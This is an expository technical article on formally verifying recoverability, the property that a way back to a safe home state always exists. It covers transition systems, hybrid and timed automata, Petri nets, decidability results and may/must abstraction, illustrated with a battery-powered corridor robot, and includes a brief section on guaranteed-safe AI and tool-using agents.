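# Checking recoverability in large, continuous and hybrid models: what can be computed, and how

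## What a recoverability check asks of a model

A system that changes over time is recoverable if, whatever has happened so far, some course of action still leads back to a safe state. A computer that its user can always reset is recoverable, and so is a drone that never flies farther than its battery can carry it home. A drone that has flown too far to return is no longer recoverable, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

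Watching the system run is a poor way to check recoverability, because a fatal sequence of events may never occur during a test. Engineers instead write a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, called a *world model*, and use a proof or a program to examine everything the model can do. This is called formal verification, and a program that works through a model's states is called a model checker.

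Recoverability is appealing partly because it is a weaker requirement than full correctness. The project page *Design-Time Computation of the Recoverability of a System* notes that proving a system entirely correct takes a lot of effort. Many systems can tolerate a broken rule if they recover afterwards. According to the project, recoverability may be easier to guarantee than full correctness, but on some models it is harder.

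### The inclusion

A *transition system* is a set of states together with a relation → that holds between s and t when the system can go from s to t in one step. Choose a set I of initial states and a set H of states that count as recovered, the *home set*. Two more sets follow:

- the *reachable set* Post\*(I), all states that the system can get into from I in zero or more steps;
- the *recoverable set* Pre\*(H), all states from which zero or more steps lead into H.

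The system is recoverable when the set of states reachable from I lies inside the set of states that can reach H: Post\*(I) ⊆ Pre\*(H). *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and Its Ackermannian Complexity* (Jančar and Leroux, 2022) uses this definition for Petri nets, a standard model of parallel processes, and calls H a "home-space". *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2023) states the same condition for individual states: for every state q reachable from I, some h in H is reachable from q.

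Model checkers usually take the property as the temporal logic formula AG EF H. A means "on all runs", E means "on some run", G means "at every moment", and F means "at some moment, now or later". So EF H is true in a state exactly when some run from that state enters H, that is, when the state belongs to Pre\*(H). AG φ is true in the initial states exactly when φ holds in every state that any run from them visits, that is, throughout Post\*(I). AG EF H is therefore equivalent to the inclusion Post\*(I) ⊆ Pre\*(H).

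For example, a robot stands in a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and its battery holds 0 to 10 units. A state is a pair (x, b) of position and charge. Each move to a neighbouring cell uses one unit, and standing still uses none. Cell 0 has a charger that refills the battery to 10 when the robot arrives. The robot starts at (0, 10), and H is the set of states with x = 0.

Going straight home from (x, b) uses x units of charge, and no route uses less, so a state is recoverable exactly when b ≥ x. This holds for 66 of the 121 pairs. Suppose first that the robot can move either way whenever it has charge. Six moves outward take it to (6, 4), where it is six cells from home with only four units of charge, so it cannot get back. Of the 31 states this robot can reach, 15 are unrecoverable.

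Now suppose the robot may move outward only when b ≥ x + 2. An outward move adds one to x and takes one from b, so the margin b − x shrinks by two, and the rule keeps it from going below zero. Inward moves leave the margin unchanged. Every reachable state therefore satisfies b ≥ x, and the rule never forbids the inward moves that take the robot home, so this guarded robot is always recoverable. The farthest it gets is (5, 5), which it reaches from (4, 6), where the rule still allows an outward move because 6 ≥ 4 + 2. At (5, 5) the rule forbids going farther.

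When the whole graph of states fits in memory, two searches are enough to check recoverability, one forward from I and one backward from H along reversed moves. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (2015) does the backward search when H is the set of states in which a program has terminated. This search takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

No move leads out of the set of lost states, because a state with a way back into Pre\*(H) would itself belong to Pre\*(H). A few states can therefore represent all the lost ones. Once lost, the free robot can always run its battery down and end in one of five dead ends: (2, 0), (4, 0), (6, 0), (8, 0) or (10, 0). Odd cells are excluded because x + b stays even. The robot is recoverable if and only if it cannot reach any of the five. Jančar and Leroux call such a set a *non-reachability core*. Their proof that it is decidable whether H is a home-space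 of a Petri net computes such a core, which turns "H is not a home-space" into an ordinary reachability question.

### Safety and inevitability

People confuse recoverability with two more familiar properties, safety and inevitability. *Abstract Framework for All-Path Reachability Analysis toward Safety and Liveness Verification* (2026) defines safety as the requirement that no execution, finite or infinite, reaches an error state (AG ¬bad). Inevitability requires that every run from every reachable state returns to H (AG AF H). Suppose "bad" means having an empty battery away from the charger, and another robot never makes a move that would leave it in that condition.

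| Robot | Safe (AG ¬bad) | Recoverable (AG EF H) | Return inevitable (AG AF H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | no | no | no |
| Miserly | yes | no | no |
| Guarded | yes | yes | no |
| Guarded, without the option of standing still | yes | yes | yes |

The miserly robot can walk to (9, 1) and stand there for ever, safe but no longer useful. The guarded robot can always return, but its return is never guaranteed because it can stand at (5, 5) for ever. Memmi notes the same gap for single transitions. A transition is "live" if the system can always reach a state where it can execute it, yet some infinite run may never do so. Recoverability also doesn't imply safety. If the rules put cell 4 and everything beyond it off limits, the guarded robot would break them and still be recoverable.

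Recoverability is difficult to check because it requires that for all reachable states there exists a run home, and a single run can neither confirm nor refute this. By contrast, one finite run into a bad state refutes safety, and one run that never reaches home refutes inevitability. To refute recoverability, one must find a reachable state and show that no run from it leads home, while confirming it requires a way home from every reachable state.

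There is some evidence that the alternation makes checking harder. In *On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems*, Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2021) model drones that must photograph certain sites regularly and recharge at a base. Over a bounded time, deciding whether *some* good run exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether *all* runs are good is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a polynomial-time program can solve if it can query an NP solver. Deciding whether a good continuation exists from every point the drones reach is in Π₂ᵖ, the class of for-all-there-exists problems, which contains Δ₂ᵖ. The last two results are upper bounds, so they suggest this ranking but don't prove it.

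Because of the alternation, recoverability also can't be defined by a property of individual runs. Suppose a system were recoverable exactly when all its runs had some property P. The guarded robot is recoverable, so all its runs have P. If its wheels are damaged so that they turn only outward, every run of the damaged robot is also a run of the healthy one and therefore has P. The damaged robot would then be recoverable, but it gets to (5, 5) and stays there, so no such P exists.

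This affects the choice of tools, because many formalisms describe a system by the set of its runs. One is TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, and Lamport had to devise a special method for proving "always possibly" statements in it, which he describes in *Proving Possibility Properties*. According to the newsletter Computer Things, the specification languages Alloy and TLA+ have no native operator even for simple possibility.

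Lamport also doubts that such checks are useful, since a user can always press a key and there is little point in knowing that a letter might then appear on the screen. In a later note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he concludes that these results reveal nothing interesting about a system, though they can expose a faulty model, such as one in which nobody can press the key. That seems right for keyboards but too strong for robots, because how useful the check is depends on who makes the choices. The corridor robot makes all of its own, so if a path home exists, the robot can take it. Once wind makes some of the moves, EF H can hold because of a single path on which the wind happens to blow homeward, and knowing that it holds is then of little use.

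Partly for this reason, authors use the word "recoverability" for different things. For Kanovich and colleagues, it means that runs which have so far broken no rule never reach a *point of no return*, a state that breaks no rule itself but from which every infinite run eventually does. Their definition has no home set. If the only rule is to avoid an empty battery, the robot waiting at (9, 1) passes their test, since it can wait for ever. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) goes further and requires a supervisor that brings a lost drone back however the system behaves. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) requires every run to return to a lower level of risk within a fixed number of clock ticks, which is inevitability with a deadline. To interpret a claim that a system "is recoverable",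 a reader first needs to know which of these properties the claimant checked.

### Models with continuous variables

Real robots move continuously rather than from cell to cell. A *hybrid model* combines discrete modes with variables that change continuously. It usually takes the form of a hybrid automaton, which has finitely many modes. In each mode, differential equations govern the variables, and a condition limits how long the system may stay. Each jump between modes has a guard that determines when the system may take it, and a jump may also reset variables.

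The corridor robot needs three modes. In *outbound*, x grows at rate 1 and b falls at rate 1. In *inbound*, both fall at rate 1. In *charging*, x stays at 0 and b rises. The robot may turn from outbound to inbound at any time, starts charging when it reaches x = 0, and sets out again when b = 10. It can stay outbound only while b ≥ x, so it must turn at (5, 5) at the latest. The cell version needed a margin of two because a single step could reduce the margin by two units. This version has no steps, so it needs no margin, though a controller that reads its battery gauge once a second would need some.

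A state is now a mode plus two real numbers, and a move is either a jump or a stretch of continuous motion of any length. All the definitions, including AG EF H, still apply with this reading. But we can no longer list the states, because the inbound ones alone fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5).

### Where AI comes in

Much of the current interest in proving properties of world models comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It proposes giving AI systems quantitative guarantees built from three parts: a *world model*, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. *The Singapore Consensus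 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has since listed the approach among its research areas. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in temporal logic, and they use "safety" more broadly than verification researchers do, to cover whatever requirements matter most. AG EF H is therefore a candidate specification, although they do not name it. The closest thing in their proposal is a trustworthy backup that can take a system such as a self-driving car to a safe state when its main controller has to go offline.

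Work on AI agents that call software tools mostly uses the plain-safety form. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) puts every state in which a harmful or irreversible call has occurred into an unsafe set that the model can never leave, so somebody has to decide in advance which calls are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts calls into five classes by the means of recovery that the deployer has declared. A call's class doesn't always determine whether an undo will work, because that also depends on the state in which one tries it. In the paper's example, a saved copy undoes an edit to a private file, but restoring the copy can erase a colleague's later work. A recoverability check can test whether recovery is possible from each state, provided the model includes the colleague's actions.

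### "Yes", "no" and "unknown"

A check is *sound* if its "yes" is always correct, and *complete* if it returns "yes" for every model that has the property. Soundness or completeness alone is of little use, because a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "yes" is complete.

One unsound check of the free robot explores every run of up to five moves and prints "yes" if a way home exists from each state. After five moves the robot is at (5, 5) at worst, so the check prints "yes", but a sixth move can take the robot to (6, 4), from which it cannot get home. A sound but incomplete check tests whether b ≥ 2x in every reachable state. That would imply b ≥ x, so a "yes" is trustworthy, but the guarded robot fails the test at (5, 5) although it is recoverable. When the test fails, the only correct output is therefore "unknown".

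To prove a "no", a checker needs a reachable state and a reason why no path leads home from it. For example, the state could be (6, 4) and the reason that 4 < 6. A search that stops before finding a way home does not prove that there is none. A program may stop because it runs out of time or memory, and for sufficiently rich models no sound algorithm can always answer "yes" or "no". The definition of a verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues allows for an "unknown" answer, because the verifier returns a set of values between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no property, {1} means "yes", {0} means "no" and {0, 1} means "unknown". Anyone who relies on the result for safety has to treat "unknown" like "no".

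Soundness is also relative to the model. Suppose the corridor has a carpet that makes every move use two units instead of one. The guarded robot goes from (0, 10) to (1, 8), (2, 6) and (3, 4), where its rule stops it. It needs six units to get home and has four. The proof of its recoverability was correct, but it assumed that each move uses one unit. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rough way to estimate the effect of such errors: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a specification that covers those n steps and holds in the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.37. Recoverability has to hold over an unlimited number of steps, and the bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

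## Finding out whether an exact answer is computable

Whether a checker can always answer "yes" or "no" depends on the class of models it has to handle. A question is *decidable* for a class if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every model in the class and always stops. It is *semi-decidable* if an algorithm stops whenever the answer is "yes" but may run for ever otherwise. If a question is undecidable for a class, every sound tool will fail to answer it for some models in the class, but it can still be answered for others. For example, no algorithm can decide recoverability for every model in the continuous corridor robot's class, yet a few lines of arithmetic settled it for the robot.

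A model's class depends on what its variables can do. If the model has finitely many states, reachability and recoverability are both decidable, although a model built from many modules can have so many states that the problem is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). If the variables are unbounded integers, decidability depends on whether the model can test one for zero. If they are real-valued and change over time, it depends on whether they all run at the same constant speed, whether the model resets a variable each time its speed changes, and whether any guard compares two variables. These details matter because a few simple features are enough to let a hybrid automaton run arbitrary programs.

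### How a hybrid automaton runs a program

A *two-counter machine* has a finite list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative integers of any size. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, or choose the next instruction according to whether a counter is zero. With a suitable encoding of the input, these machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell for every one of them whether it halts. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows how to turn any two-counter machine into a hybrid automaton that can enter a certain mode exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can therefore decide reachability for every hybrid automaton.

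The automaton has to store the counter value u, an unbounded integer, in a bounded variable, so it stores 2^(1−u). A counter value of 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.25. Adding one to the counter halves the stored number, and subtracting one doubles it.

A clock *a* divides the automaton's run into rounds of four seconds. A second clock, *c*, holds the stored number. It also runs at speed 1 and restarts from 0 whenever it reaches 4. If *c* begins a round at 0.25, it reaches 4 after 3.75 seconds, restarts, and is back at 0.25 when the round ends, so the number is preserved. A third clock holds the other counter in the same way.

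To do the arithmetic, the automaton needs one variable *z* that can run at speed 1 or 2. Suppose the counter holds 3, so *c* begins at 0.25, and the instruction is to add one.

1. In the first round *z* runs at speed 1. When *c* reaches 4, both *c* and *z* restart from 0. A quarter of a second remains, so the round ends with *z* = 0.25, a copy of *c*.
2. In the second round *z* runs at speed 2 and takes 3.875 seconds to climb from 0.25 to 8. At that moment the automaton restarts *c* from 0. An eighth of a second remains, so the round ends with *c* = 0.125, which is the code for 4.

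Subtracting one uses the two speeds in the opposite order. The first round runs *z* at speed 2 and ends with *z* = 0.5. The second round runs *z* at speed 1 and restarts *c* after 3.5 seconds, which leaves *c* at 0.5, the code for 2. A counter is zero when its clock equals 2 at the start of a round, and a guard can test that.

No variable in the construction ever exceeds 8, so bounding the variables does not make reachability decidable. The construction works within these bounds because there are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 2. Henzinger and colleagues prove the result for any two different rational speeds, not only 1 and 2. With speeds 1 and 0, *z* is a stopwatch, so adding a single stopwatch to an automaton that otherwise has only clocks is enough to make reachability undecidable.

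A program can still confirm that a target is reachable when every guard and speed limit is a linear inequality. It computes the states that the automaton can get into after one move, then after two, and so on, and each of these sets is a finite union of polyhedra. The search finds any reachable target after finitely many moves, but it may never stop if the target is unreachable. HyTech, an early model checker for hybrid systems, works this way.

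### Restrictions that restore decidability, and their price

A *timed automaton* is a model whose only continuous variables are clocks, which run at speed 1 and can be reset by jumps. Alur and Dill proved that reachability for timed automata is decidable and PSPACE-complete. Their proof groups the clock readings into finitely many *regions*. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if their whole-number parts agree and their fractional parts come in the same order, where all values above the largest constant in the model count as equal. The automaton can make the same sequences of jumps from any readings in a region, so a search can treat each region as one state.

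Henzinger and colleagues extend this to *initialized rectangular automata*, in which a variable's speed can vary within an interval, like that of a slightly inaccurate clock. No guard or law of motion may relate two variables, and a jump that changes a variable's speed interval must also reset the variable. The proof replaces each variable with two that track the lowest and highest values it could have reached, then rescales these into clocks. This turns an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1. The problem remains PSPACE-complete.

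Dropping either condition brings undecidability back. The variable *z* above shows this for the condition on resets, since it changes speed without a reset. For the condition on comparisons, Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a version of the construction in which no speed ever changes. Four variables run at speed 1 and a fifth at speed 2. To halve a stretch of time, the automaton starts the fast variable at some moment within the stretch. A guard at the end lets the automaton continue only if the fast variable equals a slow one that started at the beginning, which happens only if the fast one started exactly halfway.

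The reset condition is very restrictive for models of physical systems. Henzinger and colleagues introduce rectangular motion with a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. Turning the valve changes the level's rate of change but does not reset the level, so a model that covers both valve positions is not initialized. The corridor robot violates both conditions, because its position switches from growing to shrinking without a reset and its turning rule compares charge with distance. The class is better suited to communication protocols with drifting clocks, and Henzinger and colleagues report that HyTech verified one that Philips used in audio equipment.

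In *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata*, Krishna, Mathur and Trivedi (2013) instead restrict how the modes connect. They let speeds change without resets but arrange the modes in levels. Within a level, the system switches freely between modes, with no guards and one shared set of permitted values. Once it moves up a level, it can't go back down. Reachability is then NP-complete. This works for planning a single trip through a building with awkwardly shaped rooms, but recovery questions are usually about models it doesn't fit, such as a robot that repeatedly leaves a charger and returns to it under guards.

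A naive search can fail to stop even for a model in a decidable class. Henzinger and colleagues give a timed automaton with one clock that restarts every second and another that never restarts. Each second adds a new piece to the reachable set, so the search never finishes. They fix this by adding jumps that let any variable beyond the largest constant in the model move to any other value beyond it. All such values satisfy the same guards, so the jumps don't change reachability, and the search stops.

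### Recoverability is at least as hard

If a class of models allows an extra mode to be added, any method that decides recoverability for that class can also decide reachability. Given a model and a target set T, the extra mode is a trap that the system can enter from any state in T and can never leave. If the home set H is everything outside the trap, the new system is recoverable exactly when the original cannot reach T. Recoverability is therefore undecidable for any such class in which reachability is undecidable.

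The decidable classes have to be checked again for recoverability, which remains decidable for timed automata. States in the same region can match each other's moves in both directions, a relation called a *bisimulation*. If H is made up of whole regions, then either every state in a region can reach H or none can. A program can therefore check AG EF H on the finite graph of regions, using polynomial memory by exploring the graph piece by piece, so recoverability is PSPACE-complete as well.

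Translating rectangular automata into timed automata preserves less. The timed automaton can match every move of the rectangular one, but the reverse fails, so the translation can't be used to decide recoverability. The two searches from the previous section still work if every variable has bounds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the forward search from a box-shaped initial set then stops after finitely many rounds. Running such an automaton backwards gives another automaton of the same class, so the backward search from a home set made of boxes stops too. Both Post\*(I) and Pre\*(H) are finite unions of polyhedra, and comparing them takes only linear arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues do not state that recoverability can be checked this way, but it follows from their results.

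There are also signs of a gap between reachability and recoverability. For automata whose variables have a constant speed in each mode, Krishna and colleagues list reachability as undecidable with three or more variables. They prove that checking formulas of CTL, the branching-time logic that includes AG EF H, is undecidable with only two. Their proof encodes both counters in one variable as 2 − 1/(2^c₁ · 3^c₂) and uses the second variable as a clock. The corridor robot has two variables and constant speeds, so no tool can check every CTL formula on every model of its kind. But the result leaves open whether AG EF H alone is decidable with two variables.

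For models that can run arbitrary programs, the gap certainly exists. Suppose a machine counts up from zero, stops at any number n, and then runs a fixed program P on n. Let H be the set of states in which P has halted. While the machine is counting, it can always stop counting and start P, and after that it has only one possible run. The machine is therefore recoverable exactly when P halts on every n.

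For such machines, no search can confirm every "no", and no search can confirm every "yes". For the "no" case, let P ignore n and run a program Q. The machine is then recoverable exactly when Q halts, so a search that confirmed every "no" would detect every Q that runs for ever. Running that search alongside Q would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. For the "yes" case, let P run Q for n steps, halt if Q is still running, and loop for ever if Q has finished. This machine is recoverable exactly when Q never halts, so a search that confirmed every "yes" would also detect every program that runs for ever.

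This is worse than for safety, where a long enough search will find a violation if one exists. For recoverability, no amount of computing time guarantees a proof or a counterexample. The same is true of hybrid automata when one variable has speeds 1 and 2, because the arithmetic above involves no guessing and the automaton follows the machine step by step. The argument doesn't work for the stopwatch version, which halves a number by picking a value, doubling it and comparing the result with the original. A wrong pick leaves the automaton stuck, which makes it unrecoverable whatever P does.

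### Petri nets, where recoverability stays decidable

A Petri net has a fixed number of places that hold tokens, and each of its transitions removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. The number of tokens can grow without limit, so the state space can be infinite. But a transition cannot test whether a place is empty, so a net cannot directly simulate a two-counter machine. In 1989 de Frutos Escrig and Johnen proved that recoverability is decidable for nets with a single initial state and home sets of a restricted shape. Jančar and Leroux extended the result to any *semilinear* initial set and home set. A semilinear set is a finite union of sets, each consisting of one starting vector plus any whole-number combination of fixed period vectors.

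Jančar and Leroux's proof depends on a non-reachability core, which is a set of lost states such that every lost state can reach at least one of them. In a finite graph, taking one state from each group of lost states that can all reach each other but cannot reach any state outside the group gives a core. In a Petri net, the set of lost states may be infinite and have no simple description, but they show how to compute a semilinear core.

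When H is a union of several pieces, the system is unrecoverable exactly when a single run can visit the core of each piece in turn. Once the system has visited a piece's core, it can never reach that piece, so at the end of such a run it can't reach any part of H.

The problem is Ackermann-complete, so its worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The value of that function at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Reachability in Petri nets is also Ackermann-complete, so requiring a way home from every reachable state does not put the problem in a higher complexity class.

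The problem becomes undecidable if recovery can follow different rules from normal operation. Suppose a system normally follows the rules of net A, and in an emergency an operator switches it to the rules of a different net B on the same places. Recovery then requires that B can reach home from every state A can reach, that is, Post\*_A(I) ⊆ Pre\*_B(H). Jančar and Leroux point out that this inclusion is undecidable, even for a small fixed number of places. The core method fails because a lost state, from which B cannot reach home, may become one from which it can after one more move of A, so the lost states need not lead into any core.

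A designer can get round this by requiring a stronger property than the inclusion. The designer combines A and B into one net, with an extra token that records which rules are in force, and takes the home set to be the home states under the rules of B. Recoverability of the combined net is decidable. It requires a path to the home set both at the moment of the switch and from every half-finished recovery, including one in which the operator has already made a poor move. For most emergency procedures, this property is also better than the inclusion.

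### Slack instead of infinite precision

The hybrid constructions are arguably physically unrealistic. The automaton stores the counter value 40 as 2^(−39), so it has to restart a clock to within about two picoseconds, and storing the next value requires twice the precision. If undecidability comes from infinite precision, a realistic amount of imprecision might remove it.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) developed one version of this idea in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*. Their algorithm takes a tolerance δ > 0 and a statement about real numbers in which every "for all" and "there exists" ranges over a bounded interval. It answers either that the statement is true or that the statement is false once its inequalities are tightened by δ. If both are correct, it may return either. Such a *δ-decision* is always computable, even when the statement contains sines, exponentials or solutions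 of differential equations, for which the exact question is undecidable.

For example, the statement to check might be that the corridor robot has enough charge to get home from every point where it may turn. Under the rule b ≥ x, this is true with no slack, because the robot can turn at (5, 5), so the algorithm may return either answer. If the robot has to turn while b ≥ x + 0.1 still holds, then with δ = 0.01 the algorithm must return "true". A "true" answer is exact, so the check remains sound, but it may reject a recoverable system that has too little margin. Because the intervals are bounded, one such statement also covers only a limited stretch of time.

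In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) do without δ. They work in differential dynamic logic, in which a program α can combine assignments, tests, differential equations and loops. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that some run of α ends in a state where φ holds, and [α]φ means that every run does. They require claims to be proved to use strict inequalities (x > 0) and assumptions to use non-strict ones (x ≥ 0). A true claim then stays true under a sufficiently small disturbance, and nobody has to specify how small. This rules out exact equality tests, which matters little in practice because no sensor can confirm that a real number is exactly 0.

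They prove that every valid reachability statement of this form has a proof in their system. The statement "from every state in a closed bounded set K, some run reaches H" belongs to the fragment, provided that strict inequalities define H and the tests inside the program. The grammar permits loops inside ⟨ ⟩ and "for all" over closed intervals. For the corridor robot, K can be the triangle of inbound states with corners (0, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), but H has to be a docking zone such as x < 0.1 rather than a point. The robot must also keep b > 0 on the way. From (5, 5) it arrives at x = 0.09 with 0.09 units left, so the statement is true and the theorem guarantees a proof.

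The proof first removes the loop. For each n, the states from which n repetitions suffice form an open set, and together these sets cover K. Because K is closed and bounded, finitely many of them cover it, so a single n works for all of K. The proof then replaces continuous motion with small steps that have an explicit error bound. This leaves a problem in real arithmetic, which is decidable.

Full recoverability cannot be expressed in this fragment. It would be written [α\*]⟨α\*⟩H, where α\* means "repeat α any number of times", but loops are not allowed inside [ ]. Abou El Wafa and Platzer explain that with a loop that keeps adding one to x, [ ] would mean "for every natural number", and no proof system can be complete for such statements. The machine that picks its own input runs into the same obstacle. One can work around it by finding a closed bounded set K that contains the initial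 states and that no move leaves, then proving that H can be reached from every state in K. Earlier work that Abou El Wafa and Platzer cite gives complete rules for proving that no move leaves a given set, but one still has to find a suitable K, if one exists.

The theorem guarantees that a systematic search will find a proof if the statement is true, but it gives no bound on how long this takes, so a week without a result does not show whether the statement is true. Completeness does rule out weak proof rules as the reason for a failed search. Earlier completeness theorems for general hybrid systems relied on an oracle for an undecidable problem. Abou El Wafa and Platzer also obtain a decision procedure for bounded statements that are either robustly true or robustly false, by searching for proofs of both the statement and its negation. This does not work for loops, because the negation of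 "some number of repetitions returns the system home" is a claim about all numbers of repetitions. They leave an implementation in the theorem prover KeYmaera X to future work.

Some questions remain undecidable even with slack. Suppose a program starts all the variables of a polynomial p with integer coefficients at 0 and can repeatedly add one to any of them. It can reach a state where −½ < p < ½ exactly when p has a root in the natural numbers, because p takes only whole values at whole numbers. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide for every p whether such a root exists. The test has a margin of one half on either side, and the question lies inside the robust fragment.

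One objection is that the additions are still exact, and noise in each of them would build up. *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Raskin, 2000) addresses a related question, proving that reachability for rectangular automata stays undecidable even if the model cannot distinguish sufficiently similar trajectories. Many systems that people want to check also contain a digital computer, which restores its bits to clean zeros and ones at every step. Its integers do not drift, so if the model gives it unlimited memory, the halting argument applies without any real numbers. The precision objection therefore holds for the picosecond clocks, but it does not make the problem decidable for models that include software with unlimited memory.

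The table compares the classes. "Only 'yes'" means that a search can confirm every "yes" but not every "no". All the entries are for systems that choose their own moves. A hostile environment turns recovery into a game and makes it harder still to check.

| Model class | Reachability | Recoverability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite graph that fits in memory | decidable | decidable | time proportional to the graph for both |
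| Timed automaton | decidable | decidable | PSPACE-complete for both |
| Initialized rectangular automaton with bounded variables | decidable | decidable | PSPACE-complete for reachability |
| Petri net | decidable | decidable | Ackermann-complete for both |
| Petri net with a separate net for recovery | decidable | undecidable | Ackermann-complete for reachability |
| Robust hybrid program with loops | only "yes" | only "yes" from a given closed bounded set; AG EF H lies outside the fragment | no bound on running time |
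| Clocks plus one variable with speeds 1 and 2 | only "yes" | neither "yes" nor "no" | no algorithm |
| Program with unlimited memory | only "yes" | neither "yes" nor "no" | no algorithm |

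## Which parts of the problem to over-approximate and which to under-approximate

When a checker cannot compute a set exactly, it can often compute an outer or inner bound instead. An *outer bound*, or over-approximation, contains the whole true set and possibly more. An *inner bound*, or under-approximation, contains only members of the true set and may miss some.

Let R be the set that a checker computes in place of the reachable set Post\*(I), and P the set it computes in place of the recoverable set Pre\*(H). Suppose R is an outer bound and P is an inner bound. If the checker finds that R ⊆ P, then

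Post\*(I) ⊆ R ⊆ P ⊆ Pre\*(H),

so the system is recoverable. If the test fails, some state lies in R but not in P. That state may be unreachable, or it may have a way home that P misses, so the answer is "unknown".

Proving that a model is not recoverable requires the opposite bounds. If R is an inner bound on the reachable states and P is an outer bound on the states that can return home, then any state in R but not in P is reachable and cannot return home.

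| Bound on the reachable set | Bound on the recoverable set | If R ⊆ P | If R ⊄ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| outer | inner | recoverable | unknown |
| inner | outer | unknown | not recoverable |
| outer | outer | unknown | unknown |
| inner | inner | unknown | unknown |

A reviewer can apply this table without reading the code if they know whether each computed set is an inner or outer bound. The five-move check of the free robot, which printed a wrong "yes", used an inner bound on the reachable set. Using two outer bounds is a more common mistake, because the standard way of shrinking a model produces them.

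### Why one simplified model is not enough

An *abstraction* is a smaller model that merges many concrete states into each block. The standard construction lets block A move to block B whenever some state in A can move to some state in B. Every concrete run then has a counterpart in the abstraction, which usually also contains runs that the real system cannot perform. These extra runs enlarge both the set of states that the system seems able to reach and the set from which it seems able to recover.

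The free corridor robot, which can move either way whenever it has charge, has 121 states. Merging its battery levels into low (0–4) and high (5–10), while keeping the eleven cells separate, reduces these to 22 abstract states. The abstraction has a move from (6, low) to (5, low) because (6, 4) can move to (5, 3), a move from (5, low) to (4, low) because (5, 4) can move to (4, 3), and so on down to the charger. Each step is possible for some low charge, but the whole route uses six units and a robot in the low block has at most four. The robot therefore can't reach the charger from (6, 4), but every abstract state has a path there in the abstraction, so checking the abstraction gives the wrong result that the free robot is recoverable.

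Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, give a smaller example, a system that raises or lowers a number x by one at each step. In a coarse abstraction, some run has x = 0 after three steps. After they split its blocks, no run does. In general, the truth of a formula in such an abstraction carries over to the real system only if every path quantifier in the formula means "all runs". Recoverability, AG EF H, does not meet this condition because its "E" means "some run".

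Making the blocks smaller doesn't steadily improve the answer either. The guarded robot, which moves outward only when b ≥ x + 2, is recoverable, and the low/high abstraction happens to give the correct "yes". If we split the empty battery from the other low levels, the abstraction lets the robot move from (2, 1–4) to (1, 0), where it is stuck, so the answer changes to "no". With all eleven levels separate, the answer is "yes" again. Piribauer and Zschuppe prove that, for some systems and branching-time formulas, every finite abstraction can be refined to a finite one where the formula is true and to another where it is false.

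### May-transitions and must-transitions

The remedy is to give the abstraction two kinds of move. Block A has a *may-transition* to block B if some state in A can move into B, and a *must-transition* to B if every state in A can. A model with both kinds, in which every must-transition is also a may-transition, is a *modal transition system*. Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan used such models in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems* (2001) to check programs against formulas that freely mix "all runs" and "some run". One of their examples is the recoverability property that, whatever the input, some execution lets the user restart the service.

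May-transitions give outer bounds, and must-transitions give inner bounds. To try to prove AG EF H, a checker follows may-transitions for the "always" part (AG) and must-transitions for the "possibly" part (EF). To try to disprove it, the checker swaps them. These searches are the first two rows of the table. If neither succeeds, the result is "unknown", so the logic has three truth values.

Godefroid writes in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* that a three-valued check reduces to two ordinary ones, so existing model checkers can run it. He also discusses a more thorough method that returns "unknown" only if some completions of the abstract model satisfy the formula and others violate it. That method can take much more computation for long formulas, and it is no more precise when no basic proposition occurs both positively and negatively in the formula. H occurs only once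 in AG EF H, positively, so the simpler check is as precise as the thorough one on the same abstraction.

A tool can compute both kinds of transition with a theorem prover or an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data has a solution. For a may-transition from A to B, the tool checks whether some state in A has a move into B. For a must-transition, it checks whether some state in A has no move into B, and adds the transition only if the solver proves that no such state exists. If the solver can't settle the question, the tool keeps the may-transition and leaves out the must-transition. Both choices are safe because they can only turn a definite answer into "unknown". Godefroid and colleagues show that computing the must-transitions takes no more computation than computing the may-transitions.

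The low/high abstraction of the robot has very few useful must-transitions. None leads out of (x, low), because a robot with charge 0 cannot move. From (x, high), an inward move leaves between 4 and 9 units of charge, which can be low or high, so it is not a must-transition to either block. The exception is cell 1, where an inward move reaches the charger and always ends at charge 10. Apart from the home states, must-transitions therefore prove recovery only from (1, high). The check now returns "unknown" for both the free and the guarded robot, which is correct but does not settle either case.

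### Refining the blocks

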